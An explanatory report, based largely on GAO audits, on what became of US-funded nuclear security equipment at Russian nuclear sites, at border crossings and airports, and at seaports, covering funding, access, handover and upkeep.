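
American staff had a reason to be at Russian nuclear sites only while contracts paid for work there. Congress has made that presence harder to restore by largely barring NNSA from funding new work in Russia since fiscal year 2015, and NNSA complained in 2019 that because it could not sign new contracts, it lacked the insight it needed to monitor security there directly, according to GAO.

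Russia's radiation monitors show that a successful handover guarantees little. NNSA lists Russia as having entered the post-transition phase in fiscal year 2013, so under the agency's rule the country had presumably met all 15 indicators. Three years later, NNSA officials told GAO that they did not know the status of any of the programme's sites in Russia.

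## What happened at Russian nuclear sites?

Nearly all the public evidence about American-funded equipment at Russian nuclear sites comes from the years when American staff could still visit some of the sites. Many systems worked, but some needed repair, and guards and employees sometimes ignored equipment that worked. Since Russia ended most of the cooperation in December 2014, outsiders have had very little information about the equipment.

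### Open gates and empty containers

GAO auditors visited nine Russian sites for a February 2001 report. They saw vaults with strengthened doors, guards watching cameras at central alarm stations, and containers with bar codes and seals that let staff take inventory quickly. They concluded that these systems were reducing the risk of theft, but they also saw problems at three sites. The left column of the table lists what they found, and the other two columns are interpretation.

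| What the auditors found | Kind of problem | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A gate to the central storage facility stood open and unattended during the day | Staff did not use working equipment | A quicker lock, or a guard at the gate |
| Guards did not respond when the visitors set off metal detectors | Staff did not use working equipment | Supervision |
| Monitors that scan for nuclear material were not working | Broken or switched off | Repair, or an order to switch them on |
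| Alarm cables lay exposed, so a thief could easily cut them | Poor installation | Covering the cables |
| Some heavy new containers were empty, while material sat in older and weaker ones | Staff did not use working equipment | Moving the material |
| Guards did not check the identity of people entering storage areas | Missing routine | Supervision |

Technical work would have solved at most two of the six problems. The open gate is the most revealing because a site official explained it. The site left it open so that employees would not have to work the combination locks whenever they went in or out. The only other checkpoint was at the outer perimeter. A bigger maintenance budget would not have made the locks more convenient.

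Money was also short, and officials at six of the nine sites said that running the systems would be difficult without American help. The Department of Energy had planned to help each site for up to three years after installation, but by 2001 it expected some to need help for longer, partly because of their finances and partly because they gave nuclear security a low priority. Its estimate for the programme up to 2020 included $823.1 million to finish installing the systems and $711.8 million to help Russia run them. The estimate was rough because the department had begun to survey needs at only six sites and didn't know what the others could afford.

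Some effective equipment needed almost no maintenance. At Mayak, a major plutonium producer, the department placed interlocking one-ton concrete blocks over trenches holding more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. By early 2001 the blocks protected over 15 metric tons, enough for roughly 1,900 bombs at 8 kilograms each. A thief would need time to move a block, and the sensors and cameras around the trenches give guards a chance to arrive first. The sensors need maintenance, but the blocks will still delay a thief if nobody pays for it.

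Other equipment wasn't worth maintaining. A panel of eight laboratory specialists reviewed the projects at 30 sites, mostly from documents and meetings, and judged that they were reducing the risk of theft at 22 sites and had so far achieved little or nothing at six. At two of those six, the department had put the equipment around the edge of the site instead of close to the material. At the Lytkarino research institute, the new strengthened doors were ineffective and needed replacing.

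### The fence that Russia did not put up

Russia was also slow to take on the running costs. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Russia failed to pay for operating and maintaining American-installed equipment at sites with weapons-usable nuclear material, so the Department of Energy planned to spend a further $171 million on upkeep. This gave Russian officials less reason to budget for the upkeep themselves, but without the money the equipment might have failed and left bomb material badly protected.

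The Department of Defense had a similar problem with fencing for warhead sites. The Russian Ministry of Defence said it needed 123 kilometres for 52 locations and agreed to install the fence at its own expense. Deliveries of the three-layer fence, which includes sensors, began in late 1997. GAO found in 2003 that the ministry had installed 42 kilometres, about a third, by spring 2002 and was more than two years behind schedule.

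The Department of Defense said that the ministry lacked the money to pay experienced contractors, and estimated the cost of installation at about $1 million per kilometre. At that rate, installing the remaining 81 kilometres would have cost about $81 million. The department would not pay because the ministry would not let it visit the sites. The ministry also did not reveal which sites had received the donated fence.

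Paying for upgrades without access was also risky. At Snezhinsk, one of Russia's weapons laboratories, the Department of Energy spent about $1 million upgrading a building its staff had never entered. An official said the department would not have approved the work under the stricter policy it later enforced. That policy protected American money but left many buildings without upgrades. In January 2003 the department had no access to 98 of the 133 buildings in the weapons complex where it thought nuclear material needed better protection.

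### Access, money and records in 2007

By 2007 the Department of Energy could enter almost all the buildings covered by its joint plan with Rosatom, at least during the upgrades. But Russia had shut American staff out of some sites once the work was finished, which made it difficult to check whether money for upkeep was being spent as intended. At the facility where systems had fallen into severe disrepair by 2002, the department expected replacing the equipment to take until fiscal year 2007, about as long as the systems had been neglected.

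Rosatom kept the Americans out of two warhead assembly plants. In November 2004 the department showed senior Russian officials around some of its most sensitive sites, including Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads, but Rosatom would not allow a visit in return. It also turned down offers of help that required no access. The department believed that the two plants held hundreds of metric tons of weapons-usable material, so for a large part of the Russian stock there was no American equipment to hand over.

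Rosatom's confidence about money and the worries at three of the four institutes GAO visited may both have been justified, because the institutes were outside Rosatom and would not have benefited from its funding.

The department had missed an earlier chance to keep better track of the sites. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had designed a way to measure whether the installed systems still worked, based on 30 elements of good security, but the department found it too complex and time-consuming. In 2001 GAO recommended that the department monitor the systems over the long term, and the department responded with the video cameras that Rosatom then refused. In 2007 GAO asked for something less intrusive, a management system that would track each site's progress on the seven sustainability elements, and the department generally agreed.

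At the warhead sites, the two American departments planned to help the Ministry of Defence write rules and procedures, build regional centres for training and maintenance, and then give individual sites warranties and spare parts. The Kola Technical Center, near Murmansk, opened in autumn 2005 to serve all the ministry's warhead and naval fuel sites in the region. With a shared centre, one team of technicians can maintain equipment at several bases from one stock of parts. But without an agreement on visits to the 44 permanent storage sites, the departments might not be able to spend the money for upkeep there, let alone check the results.

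The Department of Defense planned no further support for the warhead transport equipment it had supplied, because the ministry had not asked for any. This could mean that the ministry could manage alone, or that nobody there had planned ahead.

### Equipment that aged before the handover

GAO reported in December 2010 that NNSA had improved security at 73 warhead sites and 37 nuclear material sites in Russia. Some of the equipment was already old. NNSA planned to replace obsolete or broken equipment at the material sites and to refit systems that had reached the end of their expected lives. Russia's Ministry of Defence proposed replacing outdated equipment at 11 sites belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the country's land-based nuclear missiles. Equipment therefore needed replacing before Russia had taken over its upkeep. The ministry evidently valued the equipment enough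 to want it replaced, but it looked to NNSA for help in buying new versions.

In addition to the work required by aging equipment, NNSA was refitting 15 Russian Navy warhead sites to address vulnerabilities that nobody had known about when it first upgraded them. These sites would have needed the second round of work even if they had carefully maintained their original equipment.

Costs were rising too. NNSA spent about $100 million on sustainability in Russia in fiscal year 2009, well above the average of $63 million a year that the Department of Energy had expected in 2007 for all countries. By 2010 NNSA officials roughly estimated that work in Russia would need $150 million a year after 2012, when the agency had meant to stop paying. Of this, $110 million was for individual sites and $40 million for national projects. The estimate covers new upgrades as well as upkeep, so it isn't strictly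 comparable with the earlier amounts.

Senior officials at the Russian foreign ministry and Rosatom told GAO that the country's nuclear material was fully secure and that they saw little value in continuing to work with the Americans. Because the government kept its nuclear security budgets secret, outsiders could not check whether it was spending enough. A foreign ministry official said the agreement giving American staff legal protection in Russia should lapse in 2013. It lapsed that June, and the two countries continued to cooperate under a different agreement until the break.

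Russia could have reduced its future costs by keeping the material in fewer places. Luch, an institute near Moscow, had cut the number of buildings holding it from 28 to four by 2001. But progress elsewhere was slow. NNSA aimed to help Russia clear the material from 50 buildings and five entire sites by 2010, but cleared only 25 buildings and one site.

Sites had reasons to keep their nuclear material. Staff who worked with it received higher pay, extra holiday and early retirement. Luch also converted highly enriched uranium into a form that cannot be used in weapons, and its officials told GAO in 2001 that other sites were reluctant to send their uranium because they expected more American money if they kept it. American aid may therefore have encouraged some sites to keep buildings that Russia would later have to guard at its own expense.

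### Better ratings, with gaps

GAO compared the project teams' ratings of 25 sites in its 2010 audit with the latest ones, mostly from 2012 to 2014. The number of high ratings had risen by about half and the number of low ones had fallen by about half, but many sites still had low ratings.

With seven elements rated at each of 25 sites, there are 175 ratings. The public version of the audit does not give the number of high and low ratings, so its percentages fit very different outcomes. If 30 ratings were high and 80 were low in 2010, there would be 45 high and 40 low by the end, so nearly a quarter would still be low. If 80 were high and 30 were low, there would be 120 high and only 15 low by the end. A donor would be much more comfortable leaving in the second case.

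Organisation received the most high ratings. It also improved the most, perhaps because a director can do much to strengthen it by appointing the right people, without buying equipment. The teams may have rated the sites generously, since they had spent years helping them.

Their closing reports did contain plenty of criticism. GAO sorted the concerns in these reports into categories and found that six of them accounted for about 70 per cent of the total:

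- how well guards would respond to an incident
- whether sites tested the performance of their systems
- money for upkeep
- physical protection systems
- security culture
- access to the sites, and Russian cooperation

Funding is only one of the six. Some of the others resemble what the auditors saw in 2000, when guards ignored the metal detectors and employees left a gate open for convenience. More money can buy better detectors, but someone still has to make sure guards respond to them. Project teams also worried that cameras and monitoring equipment from the early years had become obsolete and would need replacing, which takes money.

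### What the break left unfinished

When cooperation ended in December 2014, the project teams had to leave work half done. One site had several kilometres of modern fencing, guard towers and sensors that were not yet fully installed. The site planned to finish the job, but the Americans could not go back to check whether it had done so or whether the equipment worked.

At another site, the break stopped two projects just before they were due to start. A $1 million project would have moved the guards' building so that they could reach an intruder sooner, and a $300,000 project would have provided new software for the central alarm station and other security systems. NNSA had committed the money and the two sides had agreed on the contracts, but Russia ended cooperation before signing them.

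The guards' building matters because an alarm is useful only if someone arrives in time. Suppose a vault's doors and locks delay a thief for eight minutes after the alarm sounds. If the guards need ten minutes to get there, the thief escapes, but a new building that cuts their journey to five minutes would let them stop the theft. All four institutes that GAO visited for its 2007 audit were already working with the Department of Energy to move their guards closer, so this was a familiar weakness.

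Outdated software is a less urgent problem, because an alarm station can keep running without an update. But the risk grows as faults appear and the people who understand the old version leave.

GAO could not calculate how much work remained overall because NNSA could not provide full records for all 25 sites. One project team estimated that its site had completed 90 per cent of its planned projects, but other sites had completed less. Their unfinished work included replacing ageing equipment and fitting vehicle radiation monitors at entrances. NNSA reported that at least ten of its 11 national projects were fully or mostly complete, but it could not fully document this either.

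The break ended a plan to develop numerous regulations with Rosatom, but some cooperation survived. Existing contracts continued for a while, and NNSA kept working with Rostekhnadzor, the regulator of Russia's civilian nuclear facilities. This project supported 11 regulations, including rules on how to assess a site's vulnerability to theft. The new rules are an improvement made after 2014, but few people outside Russia know whether the sites follow them.

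### Did Russia replace the American money?

Some of the people GAO interviewed for its 2020 audit believed, from their own experience and from conversations with Russian officials, that Russia was generally giving its sites enough money for nuclear security. Others doubted that it had made up for the lost American funds. GAO's summary includes only the more pessimistic view.

The two opinions are partly compatible. American money had paid for new installations and national projects as well as upkeep, so a site could lose some of it and still maintain its alarms. Russia might therefore have been spending enough to maintain existing systems but too little to replace those becoming obsolete. A site in that position could seem well protected for several years and then face a large bill for replacements.

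There was more agreement that funding varied from site to site. One expert said sites with their own income, such as from selling medical isotopes, were better able to pay for security. A few people feared managers would cut security early in an economic downturn because they cared more about activities that brought in revenue.

American project staff also said that Russian sites often lacked the money to send employees to training or to pay for a venue. This is only weak evidence of tight budgets, since a site with no money for travel may still pay its guards and repair its alarms.

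### Why fences may outlast inventories

The six nongovernmental experts GAO interviewed agreed with NNSA that insiders were the greatest threat. They thought Russian sites had probably maintained their protection against outsiders but were unlikely to be adequately protected against their own staff. They also thought site managers were more willing to put money, training and staff time into keeping intruders out than into stopping insiders.

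Inconvenience may be part of the reason. A perimeter fence hardly affects honest employees once it is up, but measures against insiders interrupt their work. They have to fetch a colleague before opening a vault, record each movement of material, and stop work for inventories. GAO found in 2010 that Russian facilities took longer to agree to upgrades they believed could slow their operations. The gate that employees left open in 2000 is a small example of the same problem.

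Managers also had little legal reason to persist. The experts said that American training had made Russians take insider theft more seriously, but that sites would probably neglect the problem unless the government required them to address it. The government had no such requirement when cooperation ended. Yet as early as 1999, a senior Ministry of Defence official had said that insiders' knowledge of security systems and procedures was the greatest threat to warhead security, according to GAO's 2003 report.

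One of the experts partly disagreed, saying that Russia's security services had tightened their control over the closed cities, which hold the vast majority of the nuclear material, and that this may have reduced the insider threat in the short term. This control resembles the Soviet reliance on surveillance, which can deter an employee from stealing but cannot replace a good inventory. The same expert worried that sites might rely too heavily on guards, stop modernising their material accounting, and be less ready for newer threats such as drones and cyberattacks.

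The experts' argument is plausible, but it is a judgement about how managers behave, not an observation of what happened at the 25 sites. GAO also interviewed American officials and laboratory staff about the threats, but the details of those interviews are classified.

### Why the outcome is unknown

Very few Americans went to the sites after 2014. Earlier visits had let the Americans check, for instance, whether the radiation monitors inside storage buildings were working. NNSA officials and project staff told GAO that the teams' closing reports probably no longer described the sites accurately.

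The facility that the Americans could not visit from 1999 through 2002 fell into severe disrepair, which shows how quickly equipment can deteriorate without outside help. But it isn't a good basis for estimating how many of the 25 sites have also fallen into disrepair. When the facility deteriorated, Russia was recovering from a financial crisis, and the department had left no plan for maintaining the equipment there. By 2014 the Russian economy was stronger and many sites had better procedures.

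The evidence for optimism is equally weak. The site with the unfinished fence may have completed it, as it planned to, or the remaining sections may still be in storage. An absence of reported thefts would not prove that the material is safe either. The *Annual Report to Congress*, an American intelligence assessment written before Rosatom replaced the Ministry of Atomic Energy, concluded that weapons-usable material had been stolen from some Russian institutes and that undetected smuggling had occurred. If smugglers could escape notice while American teams were visiting, they could also do so after the teams left.

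The American government may know more about Russian nuclear security than the public does. The Department of Energy gave GAO classified briefings on the subject, but the Central Intelligence Agency did not provide the threat information GAO had requested.

### The American funding ban

Congress's ban on funding new work in Russia has also kept NNSA away. At first, the Secretary of Energy could waive the ban by notifying certain congressional committees that a waiver was in the national security interest, justifying it, and waiting 15 days.

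Congress tightened these terms in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2017. The Secretary of Energy could then issue a waiver only if it was necessary to address an urgent nuclear-related threat in Russia and the Secretaries of Defense and State agreed. No Secretary of Energy had used the waiver under either version by the time of GAO's audit in early 2020.

The stricter condition is hard to meet because the secretary needs evidence of an urgent threat to justify a waiver, but the best way to discover a broken alarm or a missing inventory is to send people to the site. Intelligence might reveal a plot to steal material, but it is less likely to reveal that a site has stopped testing its motion detectors.

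In its May 2019 report to Congress, *Sustainment of NNSA-Funded Security Improvements in Russia*, NNSA similarly complained that it could not work with Russia even "on a modest scale". NNSA did not regard technical exchanges as assistance, because both countries shared the costs and benefits, and it continued a few under existing contracts. But American officials and project staff said the ban largely stopped them from training Russian colleagues or sharing good practice, and discouraged the two sides from staying in touch.

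Lifting the ban might not have achieved much on its own. Russia had ended most of the cooperation itself, and it would discuss nuclear security only if the United States also discussed nuclear energy, safety and science, a condition the Americans had been unwilling to accept. Russia would also have expected to be an equal partner instead of a recipient of aid. Russian officials refused to be interviewed, so GAO could not determine whether changing American law would make any difference.

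A more modest arrangement was conceivable. In 2017 two nongovernmental organisations, the Nuclear Threat Initiative in the United States and the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Russia, jointly proposed 51 projects in nuclear security, safety, energy, science and environmental clean-up. One was joint research on protecting storage sites against new threats such as drones. Exchanges like this would cost much less than new fences and could give American specialists some idea of current Russian practice, but they would not replace inspections of the old equipment.

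This was the outlook in early 2020, and the conditions for a waiver may have changed since then because Congress sets the terms of the ban in annual laws. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has presumably made cooperation even less likely. It has also put new pressure on the Russian budget, so interviews from 2018 and 2019 are a poor guide to what the sites now spend on security.

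## What happened to the monitors at land borders and airports?

American staff lost access to Russia's nuclear sites in 2014, but they could still visit border crossings and airports in most other countries where the United States had installed radiation monitors. In 2005, GAO auditors found neglected equipment at some of these places. By 2015, recipient countries were paying for the upkeep of most fixed sites, and border officers in three countries credited the equipment with catching smugglers. But more than half the sites that recipients had taken over were probably in Russia, where the Americans could no longer check them.

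### Equipment that fell between two departments

By the end of fiscal year 2005, three American departments had spent about $178 million through seven programmes on radiation detection in 36 countries. The Second Line of Defense's Core programme spent about $130 million of this. Most of the neglect GAO described in 2006 involved equipment from the other programmes.

In 2002 the Department of Energy agreed to maintain the portal monitors and X-ray vans that other agencies had given to 23 countries. It found much of this equipment needed major repairs or replacement. Its contractors then serviced the portal monitors once a year, often without knowing what was wrong until they arrived. At one Ukrainian crossing, a truck had hit a pole and snapped the communications cable in many places. The team patched the cable with connectors and planned to replace it on the next scheduled visit.

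In November 2005 the department reviewed this work and found that failures at many sites went unattended, often for months. Annual visits make such delays likely. If a monitor is equally likely to fail on any day of the year, the average wait for the next visit is six months. With that wait, a monitor that runs for 1,000 days between failures, as in the earlier illustration, is available about 85 per cent of the time. Contractors could make a repair during a trip to a nearby country, but they did so only five or six times a year.

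Two of the 23 countries received no maintenance from the department. American restrictions on aid to Belarus kept the contractors away from 38 portal monitors and almost 200 handheld detectors, and the condition of this equipment was unknown. Turkey asked the department to stop maintaining its 41 portal monitors and more than 150 handheld detectors. GAO gives no reason for the request. Turkey may have wanted to do the work itself, or it may have lost interest.

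The 2002 agreement did not cover handheld detectors, and neither department took responsibility for about 1,000 of them, including the uncalibrated one in Georgia. Many of these were in disrepair. Some models break easily, and some need new batteries every two years.

NNSA replied that its maintenance teams did ask about handheld detectors and replaced some. In fiscal year 2005 it ordered 135 for $386,000, or about $2,900 each. GAO answered that this helped only the sites the teams visited. Replacing all 1,000 at that price would have cost about $2.9 million, less than 2 per cent of what the three departments had spent, so the main obstacle was probably that nobody was responsible for replacing them.

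Some remote crossings also had weak or intermittent electricity, so the American programmes supplied generators. Where there was no fibre-optic cable, someone had to lay it or set up a radio link before alarms could reach a distant control room. Extreme heat wears out components, so the Department of Defense put heat shields around its monitors in Uzbekistan. These additions give the recipient more to maintain, since a generator, for example, needs fuel and servicing.

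### Whether to upgrade the old monitors

GAO and NNSA disagreed about the older portal monitors, which detect only gamma rays. Replacing one with the same type cost about $5,000 before installation. A monitor that also detects neutrons cost $28,000 to $55,000, and a complete site with communications and training could cost $1 million. When an old monitor broke, the Department of Energy replaced it with the same type and waited to upgrade until it could equip the whole country.

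GAO objected that these crossings were still as vulnerable as when it first reported the problem in 2002. NNSA thought upgrading single monitors was usually a waste of money because smugglers could bypass a lone monitor, a corrupt official could defeat it more easily, and it would tend to fall into disuse without training and maintenance.

The condition of the older equipment supports NNSA's argument. But equipping a whole country required an agreement with its government, and talks with Georgia, Kazakhstan, Slovenia and Ukraine had already taken longer than planned. The department had upgraded one site in Azerbaijan for about $86,000, so it could afford temporary improvements at the most important crossings.

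According to GAO, NNSA later upgraded old monitors in ten countries, including Georgia, Ukraine and Bulgaria, and retired them in five others, including Belarus and Turkey. Belarus was then almost starting over, with NNSA expecting to finish its first installation there in 2016. Turkey was not on NNSA's list of 59 partners in October 2015.

### Bribery as a fear and as a fact

Officials in all three American departments worried that border guards would take bribes to switch off monitors or ignore alarms. The guards were often poorly paid and worked in isolated places, and officials from several recipient countries told GAO that corruption was pervasive.

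GAO does not describe a case of bribery involving an American monitor. Its closest example comes from a Russian press report about a customs agent who lost his job in October 2004 for helping a smuggling ring. Ukraine's new president also reorganised the customs service in 2005 because of concerns about corruption. The lack of a documented case isn't very reassuring, because a successful bribe leaves little evidence.

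The main safeguard was to send alarms to a central station as well as to the officers at the crossing. If a guard switched off a monitor, staff at the station could see that it was off and ask why. NNSA's software also required more than one person to review and close an alarm. At some borders, the Americans put monitors on both sides so that a smuggler would have to get past two countries' officers. In Uzbekistan, the Department of Defense planned background checks and annual refresher training for border staff.

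NNSA set aside about $1 million per country for national communications systems, which link the monitors to the capital. After handover, the recipient country has to maintain these links as well as the monitors. If a link fails and nobody repairs it, the monitor still sounds an alarm, but only the local guards hear it.

### Why nobody could say what still worked

To work out what share of the equipment still worked, the Americans needed to know how much they had supplied, where it was and what condition it was in. An inspector who finds ten working detectors at a crossing needs a master list to know whether American programmes delivered ten, in which case the crossing has looked after its equipment well, or 30, in which case most of it is missing.

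The Departments of Energy, Defense and State each had a list of the equipment it had supplied, but they did not regularly share these lists. Together they had provided more than 7,000 handheld devices by the end of fiscal year 2005, and 17 countries had received some from more than one department. GAO could not determine how much of this was duplication.

The State Department relied on advisers in the recipient countries to keep track of the equipment. Five of the nine whom GAO interviewed did not know this was part of their job. Some said that other American programmes delivered equipment without telling them and that host governments did not always give accurate information about it. The State Department thought the criticism unfair because the advisers had many other duties and few resources, but under its own guidance they were supposed to record the equipment and check that it worked.

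In December 2006 the State Department assigned an office in the Department of Homeland Security to collect this information. GAO eventually closed all five of the audit's recommendations as implemented. The new database relied on information from the three departments that had supplied the equipment, so it probably recorded deliveries better than it showed which detectors still worked.

### The handover in numbers

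NNSA's figures for its own programme are more complete. The first three columns of numbers below come from GAO's 2016 audit and include the large seaports. The last column shows the share of all sites and mobile systems that recipients were paying for.

| End of fiscal year | Fixed sites equipped | Mobile systems supplied | Sites and mobile systems whose upkeep recipients paid for | Share of the total |
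|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 401 | 21 | 63 | 15% |
| 2011 | 460 | 29 | 138 | 28% |
| 2012 | 493 | 38 | 243 | 46% |
| 2013 | 513 | 54 | 350 | 62% |
| 2014 | 550 | 76 | 412 | 66% |
| 2015 | 575 | 96 | 488 | 73% |

At the end of 2015, recipients were paying for 488 sites and systems, made up of 453 fixed sites and 35 mobile systems. The fixed sites were 418 of the 530 in the Core programme (79 per cent) and 35 of the 45 large seaports (78 per cent). Recipients were paying for only 36 per cent of the mobile systems.

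NNSA calls these sites and systems "sustained", but the label mainly indicates who pays for upkeep. A country that met all the conditions at handover can later become careless about alarms, and its monitors will still count as sustained.

The counts are also cumulative. The 575 sites are all those NNSA had equipped since 1998, although fighting in Ukraine had since destroyed some of the monitors. GAO does not explain whether a site would still count as "sustained" if the recipient stopped paying.

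Russia accounts for 57 per cent of the 453 sustained sites if all of its roughly 260 sites count as sustained, as NNSA's classification of the country implies. Outside Russia, recipients were paying for about 193 of 315 fixed sites, or 61 per cent.

NNSA had equipped 82 of the 575 sites in the previous three years, and many were probably not yet due for handover, so this lower figure doesn't mean that the other countries had failed.

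### How Russia took over its monitors

The border monitors in Russia had some advantages over the fences and alarms at the nuclear sites. The programme installed Russian-made monitors, which presumably made parts and technicians easier to find. Russia was also installing monitors of its own. In April 2005 the Department of Energy and the Russian customs service signed an agreement on long-term maintenance of the equipment.

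According to NNSA's *All of Russia's Border Crossings to be Outfitted with Proliferation Prevention Equipment* (2007), a second agreement that year committed the United States and Russia to each pay about half the cost of equipping Russia's roughly 350 official crossings by 2011. NNSA would hand over the upkeep of its share to Russia between 2009 and 2013. By agreeing to pay half the installation cost, Russia showed some willingness to spend its own money, which was much less clear at the nuclear sites.

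The Russian customs service reported 50,000 responses to alarms in 2006, from fixed and handheld equipment supplied by both countries. It identified more than 480 cases of illicit trafficking, about 1 per cent of the total. These include goods that were simply too radioactive, so most may have had nothing to do with weapons material. Still, the service was responding to an average of 137 alarms a day across the country.

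The published counts of Russian sites don't match. NNSA (2008) reported that the two sides had equipped more than 200 crossings, but NNSA (2009) counted only 160 equipped sites. The lower figure may leave out crossings that Russia equipped alone. In *U.S. and Latvia Commission Radiation Detection Equipment*, the Los Alamos Daily Post reports that the American programme equipped 240 of about 370 sites, some with partial Russian funding. GAO's 2016 audit gives a range of 250 to 300.

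Russia met the handover date. The American count of sustained sites and mobile systems rose by 287 between 2010 and 2013, and Russia probably accounted for most of the increase. After NNSA lost track of the sites, its officials told GAO that the uncertainty and risks would grow the longer the break in cooperation lasted.

The only detailed figures from the Russian side come from *Customs Control System for Fissile and Radioactive Materials in the Russian Federation*, a set of slides by Kotovshikov, a senior customs official. The slides are undated, but their timeline runs to 2019. He lists 74 airports, 70 ports, 92 road crossings and 64 rail crossings. Together, these 300 sites have about 2,000 portal monitors and 7,000 handheld instruments, and the portal monitors send their alarms to a control centre at customs headquarters. He also counts about 4,400 front-line officers and 1,200 specialists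 who deal with nuclear and radioactive material.

These figures suggest that Russia kept a large system of its own, with people to run it. But one would also expect the customs service to give a foreign audience figures like these. Kotovshikov doesn't separate American-funded monitors from Russian ones or say how many work. His 300 crossings are fewer than the 350 or 370 in the American plans, which could reflect closures or a different way of counting. Russia most likely maintained many of the monitors, but no outside inspection confirms this.

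Because it had lost access, NNSA looked for places outside Russia where it could detect the same smugglers. It planned to equip another 100 sites in countries that border Russia. It also developed a "one-step-out" approach, which would put monitors at airports one direct flight from high-priority countries where it could not work. It identified 22 such airports in 17 countries and planned a trial in fiscal year 2016.

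### Vans and backpacks

NNSA supplied more vans and backpacks fitted with detectors over time, partly because smugglers learn where the fixed monitors are and cross the border somewhere else. A van can park on a different road each night, serve as a backup when a fixed monitor fails, or cover a crossing that opens for only part of the year.

One partner country could not install fixed monitors in some disputed border areas because building a checkpoint might have implied that it accepted the border. NNSA began a trial with mobile equipment there in 2008. The country later had eight vans and three backpacks, which its officers said had helped with several seizures.

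The share of mobile systems that recipients were paying for may have been low because most of the systems had been supplied recently. NNSA had supplied only 38 by the end of fiscal year 2012, and it supplied the other 58 over the next three years. Recipients had taken over 35 systems by 2015, nearly as many as had been in use for at least three years. GAO doesn't report which systems these were, so some older ones may still have depended on American money.

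Even so, mobile equipment may be harder to track after a handover. An auditor knows where to find a portal monitor set in concrete, but a van may be on patrol or in a garage. The van also needs fuel, tyres and a driver, and a police force short of vehicles will be tempted to use it for something else.

### What auditors saw in Azerbaijan, Bulgaria and Georgia

GAO's auditors looked at the equipment at 19 sites in the three countries, watched officers work and interviewed maintenance companies. The sites included training and communications centres as well as land crossings, airports and seaports. Of the 14 countries on GAO's final shortlist, these three had received the most money from the programme, so their equipment was probably in better condition than most.

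Only Georgia had taken over all its sites, in fiscal year 2012. NNSA expected Bulgaria to do so in 2016 and Azerbaijan in 2017, so GAO's auditors saw some equipment that NNSA was still helping to maintain. GAO's case descriptions leave out the country's name, so readers cannot tell whether the best results came from a country that was paying for its own maintenance.

Officers in one country described 21 cases over about ten years, which led to more than 50 convictions. Many of the 21 cases involved American equipment and training. One of the 21 was a seizure of weapons-grade uranium. In others, officers used backpack detectors to find strontium-90 and americium-241, and vans to find iridium-192. These radioactive materials cannot produce a nuclear explosion, but someone could spread them with ordinary explosives in a "dirty bomb".

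In another case, two people carrying caesium-137 avoided an official crossing because it had portal monitors. Police caught them on a harder route and used American detectors to find the caesium. The monitors helped without sounding an alarm, but only because police were also watching the border between crossings.

A second country reported 15 cases since 2009. At a seaport there, officers found caesium-137 in scrap metal and said the discovery had prevented serious contamination. Elsewhere, officers detected radium-226 in a truck leaving a country. The truck had entered through a crossing with no monitors on either side, and both governments then agreed to have them installed.

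These cases show that some equipment worked and that officers responded to some alarms. GAO does not report how many alarms officers ignored, so a response rate can't be calculated from these cases. The cases were also reported by officers and officials with an interest in presenting the programme as a success.

GAO published no failure rates or repair times for the 19 sites, though it does mention distance as one reason for delays. Its auditors sometimes travelled six to eight hours a day to reach a site, and technicians and spare parts presumably have to make similar journeys.

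Replacing the equipment was a clearer problem. A senior official in one of the three countries called the partnership a major investment by both governments, but he feared that other domestic needs would keep his own from providing enough money for the equipment. His agency was estimating future costs and trying to persuade colleagues that nuclear smuggling was a serious risk. By the time of the audit, NNSA had held preliminary discussions about long-term replacement with only two of its 59 partners.

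Staff turnover could undo NNSA's efforts to persuade foreign officials to support the programme. The auditors interviewed the director of a law enforcement agency about the programme and learned the next day that he had been replaced. His successor knew little about it at first but became supportive after several NNSA officials spoke to him. In one partner country, a government reorganisation delayed the handover of 15 sites from January 2015 until sometime in 2016.

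### What later counts add

After the 2016 audit, NNSA wrote a new plan that made the end of American support less abrupt. According to GAO, the February 2017 plan lets the agency keep buying spare parts beyond the usual three to five years if a country faces a high threat of trafficking, is committed to using the equipment and cannot afford to maintain it. The exception is sensible, but a finance ministry that knows about it has less reason to find the money itself.

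In material archived in December 2016, NNSA reported working with partners in 65 countries. By the end of fiscal year 2018, it had transferred responsibility for 81 per cent of its deployments. The comparable share in 2015 was 73 per cent if deployments include mobile systems and 79 per cent if they include only fixed sites, so the share had risen by either eight percentage points or two.

The Department of Energy still lists the smuggling detection programme among its offices, but there appears to be no public audit of the border sites since 2016. NNSA had equipped 513 of the 575 sites by the end of fiscal year 2013, so by late 2026 the original monitors at those 513 sites were older than the 13 years the United States had expected its own monitors to last. Many may still work, and some recipients may have bought new ones, but there is no public count of either.

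## What happened at the seaports?

For the 2012 audit, GAO staff visited eight container ports in Belgium, the Dominican Republic, Jamaica, Panama and Spain. GAO does not describe a broken NNSA monitor at any of them. But hardly any containers in Panama went past a monitor, and officers at most of the eight ports rarely followed up alarms with a closer inspection. Some of this low use began while NNSA was still paying for maintenance, so the end of American funding can't explain all of it.

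### What the $850 million bought

NNSA's 2008 web page *Megaports Initiative* gives a goal of about 75 ports. By 2012, the agency had raised its target to 100 ports, which it planned to equip by 2018.

By December 2011, NNSA had spent $850 million, including $547 million on work in the port countries. Most of the rest paid for project management, technical support, equipment testing and storage. NNSA spent about $1.2 million on Malta's port, and more than $51 million each on Antwerp in Belgium and Kaohsiung in Taiwan. The programme had also trained over 2,500 foreign officials.

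To decide which ports to equip, NNSA scored 1,100 ports on how attractive they would be to a nuclear smuggler. Three-quarters of the score depended on how many containers the monitors could scan, and the rest on threats such as local terrorist groups. But 18 of the 45 ports it equipped were outside its top 100. Some governments with high-priority ports refused to take part, and NNSA accepted some lower-ranked ports because their governments asked to join or offered to share the cost.

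### Which ports NNSA had handed over

GAO lists a handover date for nearly every port, but by August 2012 that date had passed for only ten of the 42 completed ports. One of the ten was Southampton in Britain, where NNSA had ended its operations altogether, and the handover in Colombia may have been late. The audit therefore mostly covers ports that NNSA was still supporting, although the eight ports GAO visited were further along than most.

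| Port | Monitors began operating | Handover date | Estimated share of containers scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antwerp, Belgium | April 2007 | January 2010 | 73% |
| Zeebrugge, Belgium | April 2009 | September 2010 | 75% |
| Caucedo, Dominican Republic | September 2008 | September 2011 | 99% |
| Balboa, Panama | September 2008 | December 2011 | 20% |
| Manzanillo International Terminal, Panama | September 2008 | December 2011 | 10% |
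| Kingston, Jamaica | June 2009 (first terminal), March 2012 (second) | June 2012 (first), March 2015 (second, planned) | 85% |
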